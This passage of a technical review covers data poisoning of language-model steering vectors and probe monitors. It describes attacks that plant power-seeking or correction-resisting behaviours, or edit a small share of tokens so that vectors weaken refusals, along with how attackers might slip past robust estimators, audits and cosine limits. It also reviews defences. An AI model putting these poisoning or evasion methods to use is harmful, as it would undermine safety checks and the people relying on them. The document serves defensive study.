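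| Corrupted pairs | Random text, straight line | Random text, near the peak | Swapped labels, straight line | Swapped labels, near the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Near the peak, swapping 20% of the labels reduces the effect by 16%, and swapping 40% reduces it by 64%. Anderson and colleagues similarly summarise their results as showing that steering withstands about 10–20% corruption and gets sharply worse after that. But with gentle steering, swapping 20% of the labels would reduce the effect by 40%.

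Raising α makes up for pure shrinkage. It has to rise by a factor of 1.67 when 20% of the labels are swapped, and by a factor of 5 when 40% are. Anderson and colleagues agree that an estimator with a tuned length would mostly be enough for these two kinds of corruption.

Ogasawara and colleagues describe a way to find the right strength α for each vector. They steer with a range of strengths, find the interval over which the score rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum, and rescale α so that this interval runs from −1 to 1. For a power-seeking vector in Llama 2, the interval ran from about −0.6 to 0.5, and beyond that the score fell again. The search should also work when some labels in the tuning questions are swapped. Swapping a random 20% of them shrinks every measured score to 60% of its original value on average, but the peak stays at the same α.

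They also propose parameterized steering, which moves each activation to a chosen position along the steering direction instead of adding a fixed amount. The target is the mean position of the positive examples at α = 1 and of the negative examples at α = −1. Retuning would still be needed, because both means come from the corrupted data. Swapping 20% of the labels reduces the distance between the two targets to 60% of what it would be with clean data.

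Retuning can't remove sampling noise, though. Swapping labels shortens the average difference but leaves its random sideways error the same size. For example, if a clean vector has length 4 and the differences of individual pairs scatter around it by about 10, the sideways error with 800 pairs is 0.35. That turns the clean vector by 5 degrees and the vector with 40% swapped labels by 24 degrees. With 20 pairs, the error is 2.2 and the angles are 29 and 70 degrees. So the finding that swapped labels hardly turn the vector may not hold for very small datasets.

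### A dataset diluted by accident

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a dataset in which most of the examples are doubtful, although nobody planted them. They wanted a small reasoning model to spend less time reflecting on its own reasoning in maths problems. The standard method treats every paragraph containing a word like "wait" or "verify" as an example of reflection. They tested this by restarting the model ten times from just before each of 541 such paragraphs. For 54% of the paragraphs, the model never reflected again in any of the ten restarts. It reflected in at least eight of the ten for only 36 paragraphs (6.7%).

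The behaviour recurred 17% of the time on average, so the researchers estimate that the steering vector retains about 17% of the signal it could have. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, the vector from all 541 paragraphs still raised the share of test problems the model solved from 18.2% to 42.6%. The vector's loss of length did not matter because the researchers had scaled it to length 1 and tuned its strength. Using only the 36 stable paragraphs raised accuracy to 49.6%, while random selections of 36 paragraphs gave 42.5%.

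The 17% figure is probably too low, because a paragraph in which the model reflected can be a good example even if the model does something else after a restart. Zhuang and colleagues also trained a probe to detect reflection, and its average confidence was 0.72 on the least stable paragraphs and 0.94 on the most stable ones. The unstable examples therefore seem to contain a good deal of the signal.

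Their explanation for why filtering helps is that random noise swamps a weak signal before the vector is rescaled. But going from 541 paragraphs to 36 random ones makes the sampling noise almost four times as large, and accuracy hardly changed. Perhaps the unstable paragraphs share some other feature that pulls the vector in a particular direction, which would make them more like coordinated corruption than random text.

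### Planting a second behaviour

Anderson and colleagues consider coordinated corruption the most dangerous kind. For each of the six behaviours, they replaced some of its pairs with pairs for another behaviour, trying each of the other five in turn, and scored both the intended behaviour and the planted one.

Whether the planted behaviour gets stronger depends on the direction of the clean vector. If the two behaviours' vectors have cosine similarity c, and the planted one is k times as long as the clean one, the corrupted vector's component along the planted behaviour is

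(1 − ε)c + εk,

as a multiple of the clean vector's length. The table gives this for vectors of equal length. The cosines are ones that Anderson and colleagues measured, and a negative number means that the vector suppresses the planted behaviour.

| Intended and planted behaviour | Cosine | No corruption | 20% planted | 40% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with AIs, resisting correction | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.34 | 0.00 |
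| Immediate rewards, power-seeking | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Coordination with AIs, power-seeking | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

In Llama, planting pairs about resisting correction in the coordination data raised the score for resisting correction. Much of this increase was probably a return to the level without steering, because the clean vector lowers that score. If the clean and planted vectors are equally long, the planted pairs must make up 40% of the data just to cancel that effect. If the planted vector is twice as long, 25% is enough, and any larger share would make the model resist correction more than it does without steering.

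The same planted pairs did not raise that score in Mistral or OLMo, although they affected the coordination score about as they had in Llama. Anderson and colleagues call such discrepancies rare and suspect that the usable range of steering strengths differs between models. Another possible reason is that both larger models accept correction very readily without steering, so they may show little change until a vector pushes them clearly toward resisting it.

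Coordination and power-seeking, however, are closely related. The clean coordination vector already has a large component along power-seeking, so a user gets most of the side effect without any planted pairs. Ogasawara and colleagues found an even higher cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for these two behaviours in Llama 2. They also measured the effect of such an overlap using clean vectors for sycophancy and warmth. Steering Llama 2 away from sycophancy lowered its warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%, and also adding the warmth vector raised it only to 30%.

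By this reasoning, an attacker who wants to add a behaviour that the clean vector lacks does best to choose one unrelated to the intended behaviour. At 20% corruption, the vector has about a tenth of the planted behaviour's full strength and 78% of the intended behaviour's. At 40%, it has about a third and 55%. Anderson and colleagues warn that users may miss an added behaviour because the vector still does what they wanted.

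### Lee–Valiant and where it fails

As a defence, Anderson and colleagues replaced the two ordinary means with robust ones. The simplified Lee–Valiant estimator, which deletes the examples furthest from a rough centre, clearly worked best and barely weakened steering on clean data. With up to 30% random text, the resulting vector steered as well as one computed from the clean examples alone. The estimator also reduced the damage from swapping up to 30% of the labels and, in all three models, the damage from planting opposed behaviours.

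The estimator failed when the planted behaviour was too similar to the intended one. When power-seeking pairs contaminated the wealth-seeking data, it treated the clean examples as outliers. The resulting vector was closer to the power-seeking vector than the plain difference of means was.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the planted examples' mean lies a distance r from the clean examples' mean. The rough centre will usually be near the mean of the whole mixture, so it is εr from the clean mean and (1 − ε)r from the planted one. If the examples scatter around their own means by s_c (clean) and s_p (planted), then

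(mean squared distance of planted examples) − (mean squared distance of clean examples) = (1 − 2ε)r² + s_p² − s_c².

The estimator tends to delete planted examples if this is positive, and clean examples if it is negative. When r is large, as it should be for random characters, the first term dominates and the method works. When the behaviours overlap, r is small and the result depends on which group is more spread out. With s_c = 40, s_p = 38 and ε = 0.3, r has to be about 20 before the planted examples are the more distant group, which is large compared with a steering vector of length 4.

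The factor 1 − 2ε also shrinks as contamination rises, which leaves the method with less signal. At ε = 0.4, the separation r has a quarter of the weight it has at ε = 0.1.

Deleting clean examples instead of planted ones makes the contamination worse. If 30% of the examples are planted and the estimator deletes the same number of clean ones, the planted share of the remainder rises to 43%. If 40% are planted, their share rises to 67%, and the robust mean then mostly represents the planted behaviour.

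For wealth and power, the practical harm may be limited because closely related behaviours have similar vectors. But the calculation also applies to unrelated behaviours. An attacker could write very uniform examples of some other behaviour, so that their activations form a tight group, and these examples might survive for the same reason. Anderson and Phillips had already found that this estimator does badly against a tight cluster at an ordinary distance from the mean.

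Anderson and colleagues also used the default settings from Anderson and Phillips, which give each estimator the true share of corrupted examples. A developer would have to guess this share, and if the guess is too low, Lee–Valiant leaves corrupted examples in the dataset.

### The other estimators

The median of means, coordinate-wise pruning and entropy scoring all did worse than Lee–Valiant, and most of their results were almost identical to those of the plain mean of the corrupted data. Entropy scoring often found no outliers, which is odd because it tended to delete too many examples on the "field" vectors. Anderson and colleagues attribute these results to the shape of the data and the shortage of examples.

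The scale of the activations may matter too. The threshold at which entropy scoring starts deleting examples assumes that clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the activations vary much less than that and nobody rescales them, even a large planted cluster will stay below the threshold.

Anderson and colleagues also tried subtracting within each pair first and then taking a robust mean of the differences. This brought no consistent improvement and usually removed less of the corruption, even though the subtraction cancels the topic of each question. The topic may have helped to identify the planted pairs, which came from another dataset with questions about other subjects. Their activations could look unusual because of the subject, even if the behaviour did not. If so, an attacker could weaken the defence by writing planted pairs about the same subjects as the clean ones.

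Increasing the training set from 800 to 8,068 examples didn't solve the problem either. Results varied less between runs, but swapped labels and planted power-seeking pairs still did about as much harm, and Lee–Valiant still repaired only part of it. This is expected for the plain mean. For the robust estimators, a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the remaining harm, since there were now about twice as many examples as dimensions. Their theoretical guarantees could still hold for much larger datasets, because the proofs require hundreds of thousands of examples.

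### Other ways of measuring the damage

Most of these results use the average score, which changes with the logits even when no answers change. For example, if corruption reduces the desired answer's logit lead under steering from 4 to 2.4, its probability relative to the other answer falls from 98% to 92%, but the model still picks it. Anderson and colleagues therefore also counted how often the desired answer had the higher logit. The results were noisier but mostly similar, and Lee–Valiant looked slightly better.

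People normally steer models that write free text, so they also removed the answer choices from some questions and had GPT-4o-mini rate the replies for the behaviour from 0 to 10. These ratings broadly followed the average score but were even noisier. Because of cost, they ran this check on only 100 questions per run and only for some of the experiments. The results support the general picture, but that much noise could easily hide a moderate side effect.

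Vectors from corrupted text had hardly any effect on the general-knowledge test, but the test has only 100 multiple-choice questions, too few to detect a loss of one or two percentage points. A developer also can't rely on such a test to detect corruption, because a vector can make a model seek power without making it worse at answering exam questions.

### How far the 10–20% finding goes

Anderson and colleagues mainly conclude that corruption of up to 10–20% does little harm. This seems about right for the intended behaviour and for corruption that nobody designed. It also fits the geometry, since the predicted turn when 20% of the pairs are unrelated is 14 degrees, well inside the cone in which steering works.

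The same 20% could be much more harmful in other settings. A user who steers weakly loses more of the effect than one who steers near the peak, and a dataset of 20 pairs gets much less protection from averaging. The planted pairs were also ordinary ones from existing datasets, whereas an attacker could select pairs whose activations differ more, or optimise the wording, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues did when they weakened refusals by replacing 4–6% of the tokens.

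The experiments tested for side effects only on the planted behaviour, which the researchers knew. Someone checking a downloaded vector doesn't know which behaviour to test, and a small loss in the intended behaviour is a poor guide to whether the vector does harm elsewhere.

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments. All six behaviours are risky tendencies of AI systems and use the same two-answer format, so it would be useful to test whether traits of style behave the same way. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a page by one of the paper's co-authors, offers roughly 1,000 pairs each for conciseness, positivity and formality, which would suit such a test.

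### Cleaning the vector instead of the dataset

Other steering methods leave the examples unchanged and try to remove unwanted parts of the finished vector. Of these, the projection by Xenos and colleagues is the best tested against a deliberate flaw. It uses the examples of other concepts to recognise shared topics. They scale every vector to length 1 and choose the strength α that gives the best score, so the 46% drop they measured on topic-skewed data comes from the vector's wrong direction rather than its length. Their method recovered most of the loss, but it may well keep a planted behaviour that occurs only in the target concept's examples.

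Ogasawara and colleagues separate overlapping behaviours by changing the coordinates of the activation space so that each steering vector has its own axis. They then steer along one axis while holding the others fixed. With sycophancy turned down and warmth turned up, the method raised the warmth score from 30% to about 42% and left the sycophancy score unchanged. In principle, the method could also hold a planted behaviour fixed, but the developer would need to suspect that behaviour and have a clean vector for it.

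Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use a method that requires no such suspicion. They score each feature of a sparse autoencoder by the difference between its average in the positive examples and its average in the negative ones, divided by how much it varies within the two groups. They then amplify the highest-scoring features, rebuild the activations and compute the steering vector from those. For six concepts in a Llama model, this raised the success rate of difference-of-means steering by 2 to 16 percentage points, or 1 to 8 of the 50 test prompts per concept.

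Dividing by the variation should lower the score of a feature that is strong in a fifth of the positive examples and absent from the rest, as a planted behaviour would be. But the method amplified 50 to 50,000 features, depending on the setting, and a long list could easily include the planted ones, which would strengthen the side effect. The method was tested by amplifying the low-scoring features instead, which usually made steering worse, but it was not tested on a dataset with planted bad examples.

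## Small edits spread across many examples

Robust mean estimators only work if most of the examples are clean. An attacker can violate this condition by changing a few words or pixels in most of the examples, and no single example has to look strange. Researchers first showed this with image classifiers, and in 2026 Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed it with steering vectors. The defences that worked best against their attack check the finished vector rather than look for bad examples.

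### Altered pictures of stripes

Researchers use concept activation vectors to find out what an image classifier relies on. To test whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random other pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The linear classifier's direction represents "striped". TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) then measures how much the network's confidence in "zebra" would rise if the activation moved a little in that direction.

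Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, slightly altered the striped pictures, which came in sets of 40, and did not change the network. Across four layers, the score for stripes in zebras fell from 0.66–0.90 to 0.17–0.44, so a user would have thought that stripes mattered much less to the network than they do. Random noise lowered the score less, by at most 0.08 in three of the layers but from 0.90 to 0.62 in the fourth, so the method is somewhat fragile even without an attack.

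The attack could also raise a concept's score. With altered pictures of corgis, TCAV rated corgis as important for recognising honeycombs. The attacker didn't need the exact network, since pictures altered for one network also lowered the stripes score in two networks with different designs, at every layer tested except one.

Brown and Kvinge then checked the altered directions by generating images that show what each one represents. The images still looked like stripes, honeycombs or scales, apart from some odd colours, so a direction can evidently keep most of its apparent meaning and still give wrong answers.

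They altered only the positive examples, but the negatives matter just as much. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the negatives are rather arbitrary, often random pictures or plain noise. In a difference of means, any shift in the average of the negatives shifts the result by the same amount. Changing the formula doesn't help much, because they show that with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a recent method called FastCAV gives exactly half the difference of means, and ridge regression with a large penalty gives nearly the same direction.

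Schnoor and colleagues also present an attack, but it manipulates the direction inside the network, not the images. In a small image classifier, it could push the scores of three classes up or down. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that any real set of negatives would produce such a direction. Contrastive pairs leave less room for arbitrary negatives because each negative has to match its positive, but whoever supplies the dataset still writes both texts.

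### Steering vectors that weaken refusals

Aidakhmetov and colleagues attacked datasets for four harmless traits: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lower case and using bold text. For each trait, they used two open models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each dataset had 20 pairs. The positive text in each pair was a prompt that included an instruction, such as to write in lower case, and the negative text was the same prompt without the instruction. They changed words in the prompts but not the instructions, making an average of about 120 edits per dataset, or 6% of the tokens they allowed themselves to change.

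The edits were meant to tilt the steering vector toward the direction that suppresses refusal, which is the refusal direction with its sign reversed. The clean vectors were nearly orthogonal to this direction, with cosine similarities of at most 0.10 in absolute value. After the edits, the similarities were between 0.22 and 0.59.

With the poisoned vectors, the models gave harmful answers to 20–55% of 100 harmful requests. With clean vectors at the same steering strength, the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight combinations and 25% in the other, lower case in Gemma. Because some vectors from ordinary datasets also weaken refusals, as described earlier, the important comparison is with a clean vector for the same trait. The poisoned vectors' rates were 19 to 51 percentage points higher.

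A larger tilt generally did more harm, but the tilt doesn't explain everything, as four of the combinations show.

| Model and trait | Rise in cosine similarity | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, bold text | 0.49 | 44 points |
| Llama, lower case | 0.47 | 51 points |
| Gemma, bold text | 0.37 | 25 points |
| Llama, Spanish | 0.35 | 19 points |

The poisoned vectors still produced the traits they were labeled with. In six of the eight combinations, the share of harmless prompts answered with the labeled trait changed by at most 7 percentage points, and in the other two it rose by 8 and 11 points. Someone who tried the poisoned Spanish vector on ordinary questions would have found it slightly better than the clean one. Only the lower-case vector for Gemma would have looked suspicious, because even the clean version worked just 14% of the time.

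Geometry helps explain how one vector can produce both effects. For lower case in Llama, the cosine similarity rose from about 0.01 to 0.48, so the vector must have turned by at least 28 degrees. That is well within the range of angles at which Anderson and colleagues found that steering still worked.

In seven combinations, the poisoned vector was 0.96 to 1.20 times as long as the clean one, so the poisoned vectors weren't simply stronger. In the eighth it was 1.78 times as long, but the clean vector there was unusually short. Whether an answer counted as harmful depended little on the judge. Three language models voted on each answer and were unanimous 96% of the time.

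The reported figures use whichever of three steering strengths worked best for the attack while the vector still seemed to work normally, because the scenario assumes that the attacker recommends a strength along with the vector. A user who picked a lower strength might see fewer harmful answers. The main tests also applied the vector only while the model read the prompt. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues repeated two combinations at lower strengths and with the vector active throughout the answer, the models still gave harmful answers 43% and 40% of the time, compared with 2% and 6% for the clean vectors.

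The attack requires the model's weights, which are available to anyone for an open model but not for one behind a company's interface. Nobody has shown that a dataset poisoned for one language model also works against another, although the altered pictures did work across image networks. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may represent refusal differently.

### No clean majority

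The attack changed only 6% of the tokens, which is consistent with the finding that steering tolerates 10–20% corruption, because Anderson and colleagues measured corruption as the share of whole pairs they replaced. The attack made at most five edits to each text. The lowest average for any combination was 116 edits, which must have touched at least 24 of the 40 texts, and therefore at least 12 of the 20 pairs. The attack thus contaminated at least 60% of the pairs, which is more than any estimator can handle.

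The two papers also measured different things. The 10–20% tolerance is mainly about the intended behaviour, which also survived the word edits, so the papers agree on that point, but the edits added a side effect.

The edited texts would be hard to find even if they were a minority, because each one's activation needs to move only a little. In the earlier example, the steering vector has length 4 and the texts' activations lie about 40 from their mean. Tilting the vector as far as in the Llama lower-case dataset means moving it by at least 1.9. If the positives and negatives each contribute half of that, in opposite directions, their activations have to move by only about 1 on average. An attacker who could alter just one of 20 positives would have to move its activation by 38 for the same tilt, and a shift that large within one pair might stand out.

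Statisticians have studied this kind of corruption separately from outliers. In *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, Pittas and Pensia (2024) consider an adversary who may shift every example, as long as the average shift along any direction is at most ρ. The plain mean is off by at most about ρ. No other estimator can guarantee much better, because if every example moves by ρ in the same direction, the dataset looks exactly like a clean one with a different mean. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) calls estimating a mean under a similar kind of corruption "trivial", since the adversary can't move the mean further than the permitted shift.

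It is trivial only if an error of ρ is acceptable. In the example, ρ is about 1 for each of the two means, which is tiny compared with the distance of 40 between a text and the mean, but not compared with a steering vector of length 4.

Robust estimators can still be useful if a dataset contains both kinds of corruption. Pittas and Pensia prove that a large family of them, which includes filters, then has an error of order

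ε√log(1/ε) + ρ + √(d/n)

for sub-Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in every direction. The first and last terms are the familiar ones for outliers and sampling noise. The estimator limits the damage from the outliers, but ρ stays in full. Aidakhmetov and colleagues didn't run robust means on their poisoned datasets, so the case against them here rests on theory, but it is a strong one.

As with whole bad examples, adding more data would help only if the number of edits stayed fixed. If each edit moved its text equally far, 120 edits would have a fortieth of the effect in a dataset of 800 pairs that they have in a dataset of 20 pairs.

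### Reading the texts

The simplest defence is to have a person or another language model read the dataset. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that seemed harmful or tampered with. It flagged 17 of the 960 poisoned texts (1.8%) and none of the 320 clean ones. In a control set, it flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts and none of the 128 harmless ones.

Even those 17 flags had little to do with refusal. Eleven came from a single prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the edits had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender" or "harem". Three more came from a prompt about eating a cow, in which the edits had replaced the cow with a person. The auditor flagged unfortunate word combinations that the edits had created by accident.

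Since the auditor never flagged a clean text, a user could make better use of the same audit by rejecting a whole dataset after a single flag. But the audit raised 17 flags across 24 poisoned datasets (eight combinations, three runs each), so at least seven of them would still have passed. An attacker could also run the audit first and replace any text it flags.

The audit fails because the harmful shift appears only in the average of the texts' activations. Each text on its own is a plausible prompt about a harmless subject. A newer model might detect more of the odd word choices, but it would still be checking individual texts rather than that average.

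If a poisoned dataset is an edited copy of a public one, comparing it word by word with the original reveals every change, which can work better than reading it. For simple traits, users can also write their own examples instead of downloading a dataset. Writing twenty prompts with and without "answer in Spanish" takes a few minutes.

### Removing the refusal component

The second defence looks at the vector. A defender who has some harmful and harmless prompts can compute the refusal direction themselves and subtract whatever part of the steering vector lies along it:

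v′ = v − (v · u)u,

where u is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The result is at right angles to u. For the poisoned lower-case vector in Llama, with its cosine similarity of 0.48, this removes 23% of the squared length and leaves a vector 88% as long as before.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that this projection lowered the rate of harmful answers by 27 percentage points on average. It closed about 82% of the gap between the poisoned and the clean vectors, and in three combinations the rate was at or below the clean one. The advertised trait changed by at most nine points in either direction, and by close to zero on average. The projection hardly affected clean vectors, except perhaps the weak lower-case vector in Gemma, so a user could apply it to every download as a precaution.

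The 82% is much better than the 11–25% reduction that Li and colleagues got when they applied the same projection to unpoisoned vectors. The defence probably did better here because it removed the same direction the attack had targeted, and that direction carried most of the harm. No attack shaped the unpoisoned vectors, and their effects on refusal may come through several directions at once. The 82% may therefore be close to a best case.

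Other work supports the idea that refusal has more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that each control refusal, and cones in which every direction does. They also found that two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, since intervening on one can change the effect of the other in later layers. A vector with no component along u could therefore still weaken refusals, either by acting along another refusal direction or by changing the effect of u in later layers.

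*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. In a Gemma model, most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

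Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the model largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals much more broadly. A defender might therefore do better by computing u from a wide range of refused prompts or projecting out several directions, but this needs testing on poisoned vectors.

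### Rejecting vectors and measuring refusals

Instead of repairing vectors, a user or a sharing site could reject any vector whose cosine similarity to the direction that suppresses refusal exceeds a set limit. A limit of 0.10 would separate the clean vectors from the average poisoned vector in all eight combinations.

An attacker who knows the limit can try to stay below it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this for lower case in Llama, where the original attack had done the most harm. The clean vector produced harmful answers 4.3% of the time, and the unrestricted attack 55%. With a limit of 0.10, the adapted attack produced them 5.7% of the time, which recovers only 3% of the gap between those two rates. It recovered at most 9% at any of the five limits they tried, the highest of which was 0.30.

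The looser limits are less safe than this suggests. With the limit at 0.30, the adapted attack reached a cosine similarity of only 0.21. In another combination, the original attack averaged only 0.22, so its vector would have passed a limit of 0.30, yet the rate of harmful answers was at least 20% in every combination. The adapted attack also kept aiming at the same direction, so the test doesn't show whether the limit would stop an attack that uses a different one.

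A limit on the angle also doesn't account for the steering strength, α. The push against refusal is proportional to the product of α, the vector's length and the cosine similarity. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.10 at α = 4 pushes as hard as an equally long vector with 0.20 at α = 2. It would make sense to limit this product, calculated at the α the user plans to use.

One can also avoid choosing a direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) proposes optimising a steering vector with penalties for losing its intended effect, for making the model less likely to refuse harmful prompts than it is without steering, and for making it more likely to refuse harmless ones. Because the second penalty measures refusals themselves, it should respond to lost refusals whichever direction causes them.

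The most direct check is to steer the model and send it harmful requests. Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that users have to do this, since trying a vector on ordinary prompts and recomputing it from its texts both miss the attack. It doesn't take many requests, because if a vector makes the model answer 20% of harmful requests, the chance that the model refuses all of 20 randomly chosen ones is about 1%. Running the same requests without steering provides a baseline, since some models already answer a few of them.

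### Directions nobody checked

All of these vector checks are about refusal. Projection removes the vector's component along the refusal direction u and leaves the rest unchanged, which in a 4,096-dimensional space is 4,095 dimensions. If the edits had tilted the vector towards flattery, or towards recommending some company's products, and that direction had little overlap with refusal, projection would have kept nearly all of the tilt, and the vector would still have passed the cosine limit.

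Yan, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this risk in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026). They built a steering add-on that promoted chosen brands while refusals stayed high, and found that none of eight steering libraries verified downloads with signatures or hashes.

A defender can project out more directions, but needs to think of each one and have clean examples to compute it from. Projection also shortens the steering vector and changes its direction, and both effects are larger when the unwanted behaviour is close to the wanted one. Anderson and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.80 between the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and seeking power. Projecting power-seeking out of the coordination vector would leave only 60% of its length and turn it 53 degrees from its original direction.

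Refusal is an unusually easy case for the defender because researchers have studied its direction for years, public sets of harmful prompts exist, and refusals are easy to recognise in the output. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried only this target, so nobody knows yet whether small edits can tilt a vector as far towards other behaviours. For those, a defender may not have a known direction or a test.

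## Poisoned training data for linear probes

When a probe is used as a monitor, bad training data changes which texts it flags but not what the model writes. No one seems to have published an experiment that planted chosen examples in the training data of a language-model monitor and then measured what the monitor missed. Two studies flipped probe labels at random, and the rest of the evidence comes from theory and from linear classifiers trained on other kinds of data.

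### Probes trained on flipped labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the larger of the two tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested whether probes built on sparse autoencoder features perform better than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels are wrong. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they trained probes on up to 1,024 activations from a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, and tested the probes on clean labels. The sparse autoencoder probes did not perform better on average at any level of noise, and the result was the same with a Llama model.

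The test used AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't reveal damage to a probe's threshold.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes a smaller test that flipped 5%, 10% and 15% of the labels. The correlation between a probe's output and sparse autoencoder features fell only slightly.

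Theory suggests why random label flips do little harm when labels are plentiful. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies a difference-of-means vector by 1 − 2ε, as it does in steering, but leaves the sampling noise about the same. That noise falls with the square root of the number of examples, n, so the mislabeled dataset is about as good as a clean one with (1 − 2ε)²n examples. With 1,024 examples, flipping 10% of the labels leaves the equivalent of 655 clean examples, flipping 20% leaves 369, and flipping 40% leaves 41.

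Real labelling errors can be worse because they often have a common cause. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset about grammar, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with only 13% in an earlier check, so some of the disagreements may be the models' mistakes. Measured against the vote, a probe trained on the original labels was about as accurate as the labels. But on the sentences with disputed labels, it did considerably worse than a classifier that used a single sparse autoencoder feature. The probe had apparently learned some of the annotators' errors.

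A probe can also learn the wrong feature from a dataset whose labels are all correct. In one dataset contrasting human and ChatGPT writing, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The probe trained on it responded most strongly to punctuation when run on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

### When a probe is a difference of means

Some probes are almost exactly differences of means, so the earlier results about means apply to them directly. Schnoor and colleagues show this for ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares and adds a penalty on large weights. Write yᵢ = 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and let X be the matrix whose columns are the n activations aᵢ. In their scaling, ridge regression minimises

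‖y − Xᵀw/√n‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, called regularisation. The solution is

w = (XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹ · Xy/√n.

If λ is much larger than the variation in the data, the matrix in brackets is nearly λI, and its inverse just divides by λ. With λ = √n this leaves

w ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢaᵢ = (1/n) · (sum of the positives − sum of the negatives).

When each class has n/2 examples, that is half the difference of means, which has the same direction as the full difference. Moving a share ε of the positives by R at right angles to the clean vector v therefore turns this probe by the same angle as it would turn a steering vector. The tangent of that angle is εR/‖v‖.

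Whether λ = √n is large enough depends on the scale of the activations. For 800 examples, λ is about 28. Suppose the activations lie at a distance of 40 from their mean, which gives a total variance of 1,600, and text length accounts for 9% of it. The variance along the length direction is then 144, and ridge regression gives that direction about a sixth of the weight it gives one with almost no variance. Compared with a difference of means, such a probe is less sensitive to bad examples that differ in length and relatively more sensitive to those that differ in ways clean texts rarely do.

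The classes also have to be balanced. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, the negatives make up almost all of the sum in the formula. Either weighting the classes equally or fitting an offset b without a penalty fixes this.

Other probes behave like the difference of means under a strong penalty. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove that a support vector machine with a strong enough penalty on its weights gives the same direction as the difference of means if the classes are balanced. They wanted this direction because it protects against random label noise. Logistic regression also approaches it as the penalty grows.

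### Probes with little regularisation

That protection can disappear when the penalty is weak. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2010 that for some data, any amount of random label noise can make logistic regression, support vector machines and similar methods no better than guessing. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested a version of Long and Servedio's example with three distinct points, all labeled positive. A quarter of the examples were at (1, 0), a quarter at (0.5, 2.5) and half at (0.5, −0.5).

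A classifier with a large first weight classifies all three points correctly, but it incurs a large loss on each copy of (1, 0) with a flipped label. Relying more on the second coordinate reduces this loss and still classifies the second point correctly, but it misclassifies the third. With 20% of the labels flipped, a support vector machine with almost no penalty misclassified 21% of test examples on average, and with 40% flipped it misclassified 42%. The difference of means made no errors in either case. The example is artificial and needs a classifier without an offset, so it shows only that this failure is possible.

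Strong regularisation can also increase error when the labels are clean. On one of four ordinary datasets in the same paper, the difference of means had an error of 19% with clean labels, compared with 5% for the support vector machine. The support vector machine did worse than the difference of means only when 20% of the labels were flipped, which raised its error to 21%. A developer who trusts the labels would reasonably choose weaker regularisation.

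The choice matters even more when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because a linear classifier can then usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including wrong ones. Given 1,600 texts in 4,096 dimensions, a logistic probe trained for long enough with almost no penalty will reproduce the wrong label for every mislabelled text. A new text that closely resembles a mislabelled one will probably get the wrong score too.

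Developers often choose the penalty by checking several values on a validation set. Random label flips in that set do little harm. If the classes are balanced, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the measured AUC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2ε, so with 20% flipped, a true AUC of 0.95 appears as 0.77 and one of 0.90 as 0.74. The better probe still tends to score higher, although chance affects the ranking more. Deliberately planted errors may change the ranking itself. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided the problem by not using the corrupted validation data to choose between methods.

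### A sound direction with a bad threshold

A monitor with a perfect direction can still fail if its threshold is wrong. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes a common rule for difference-of-means probes, which sets the threshold τ halfway between the projections of the two class means onto the direction. Anything that moves one class mean along the direction therefore also moves the threshold.

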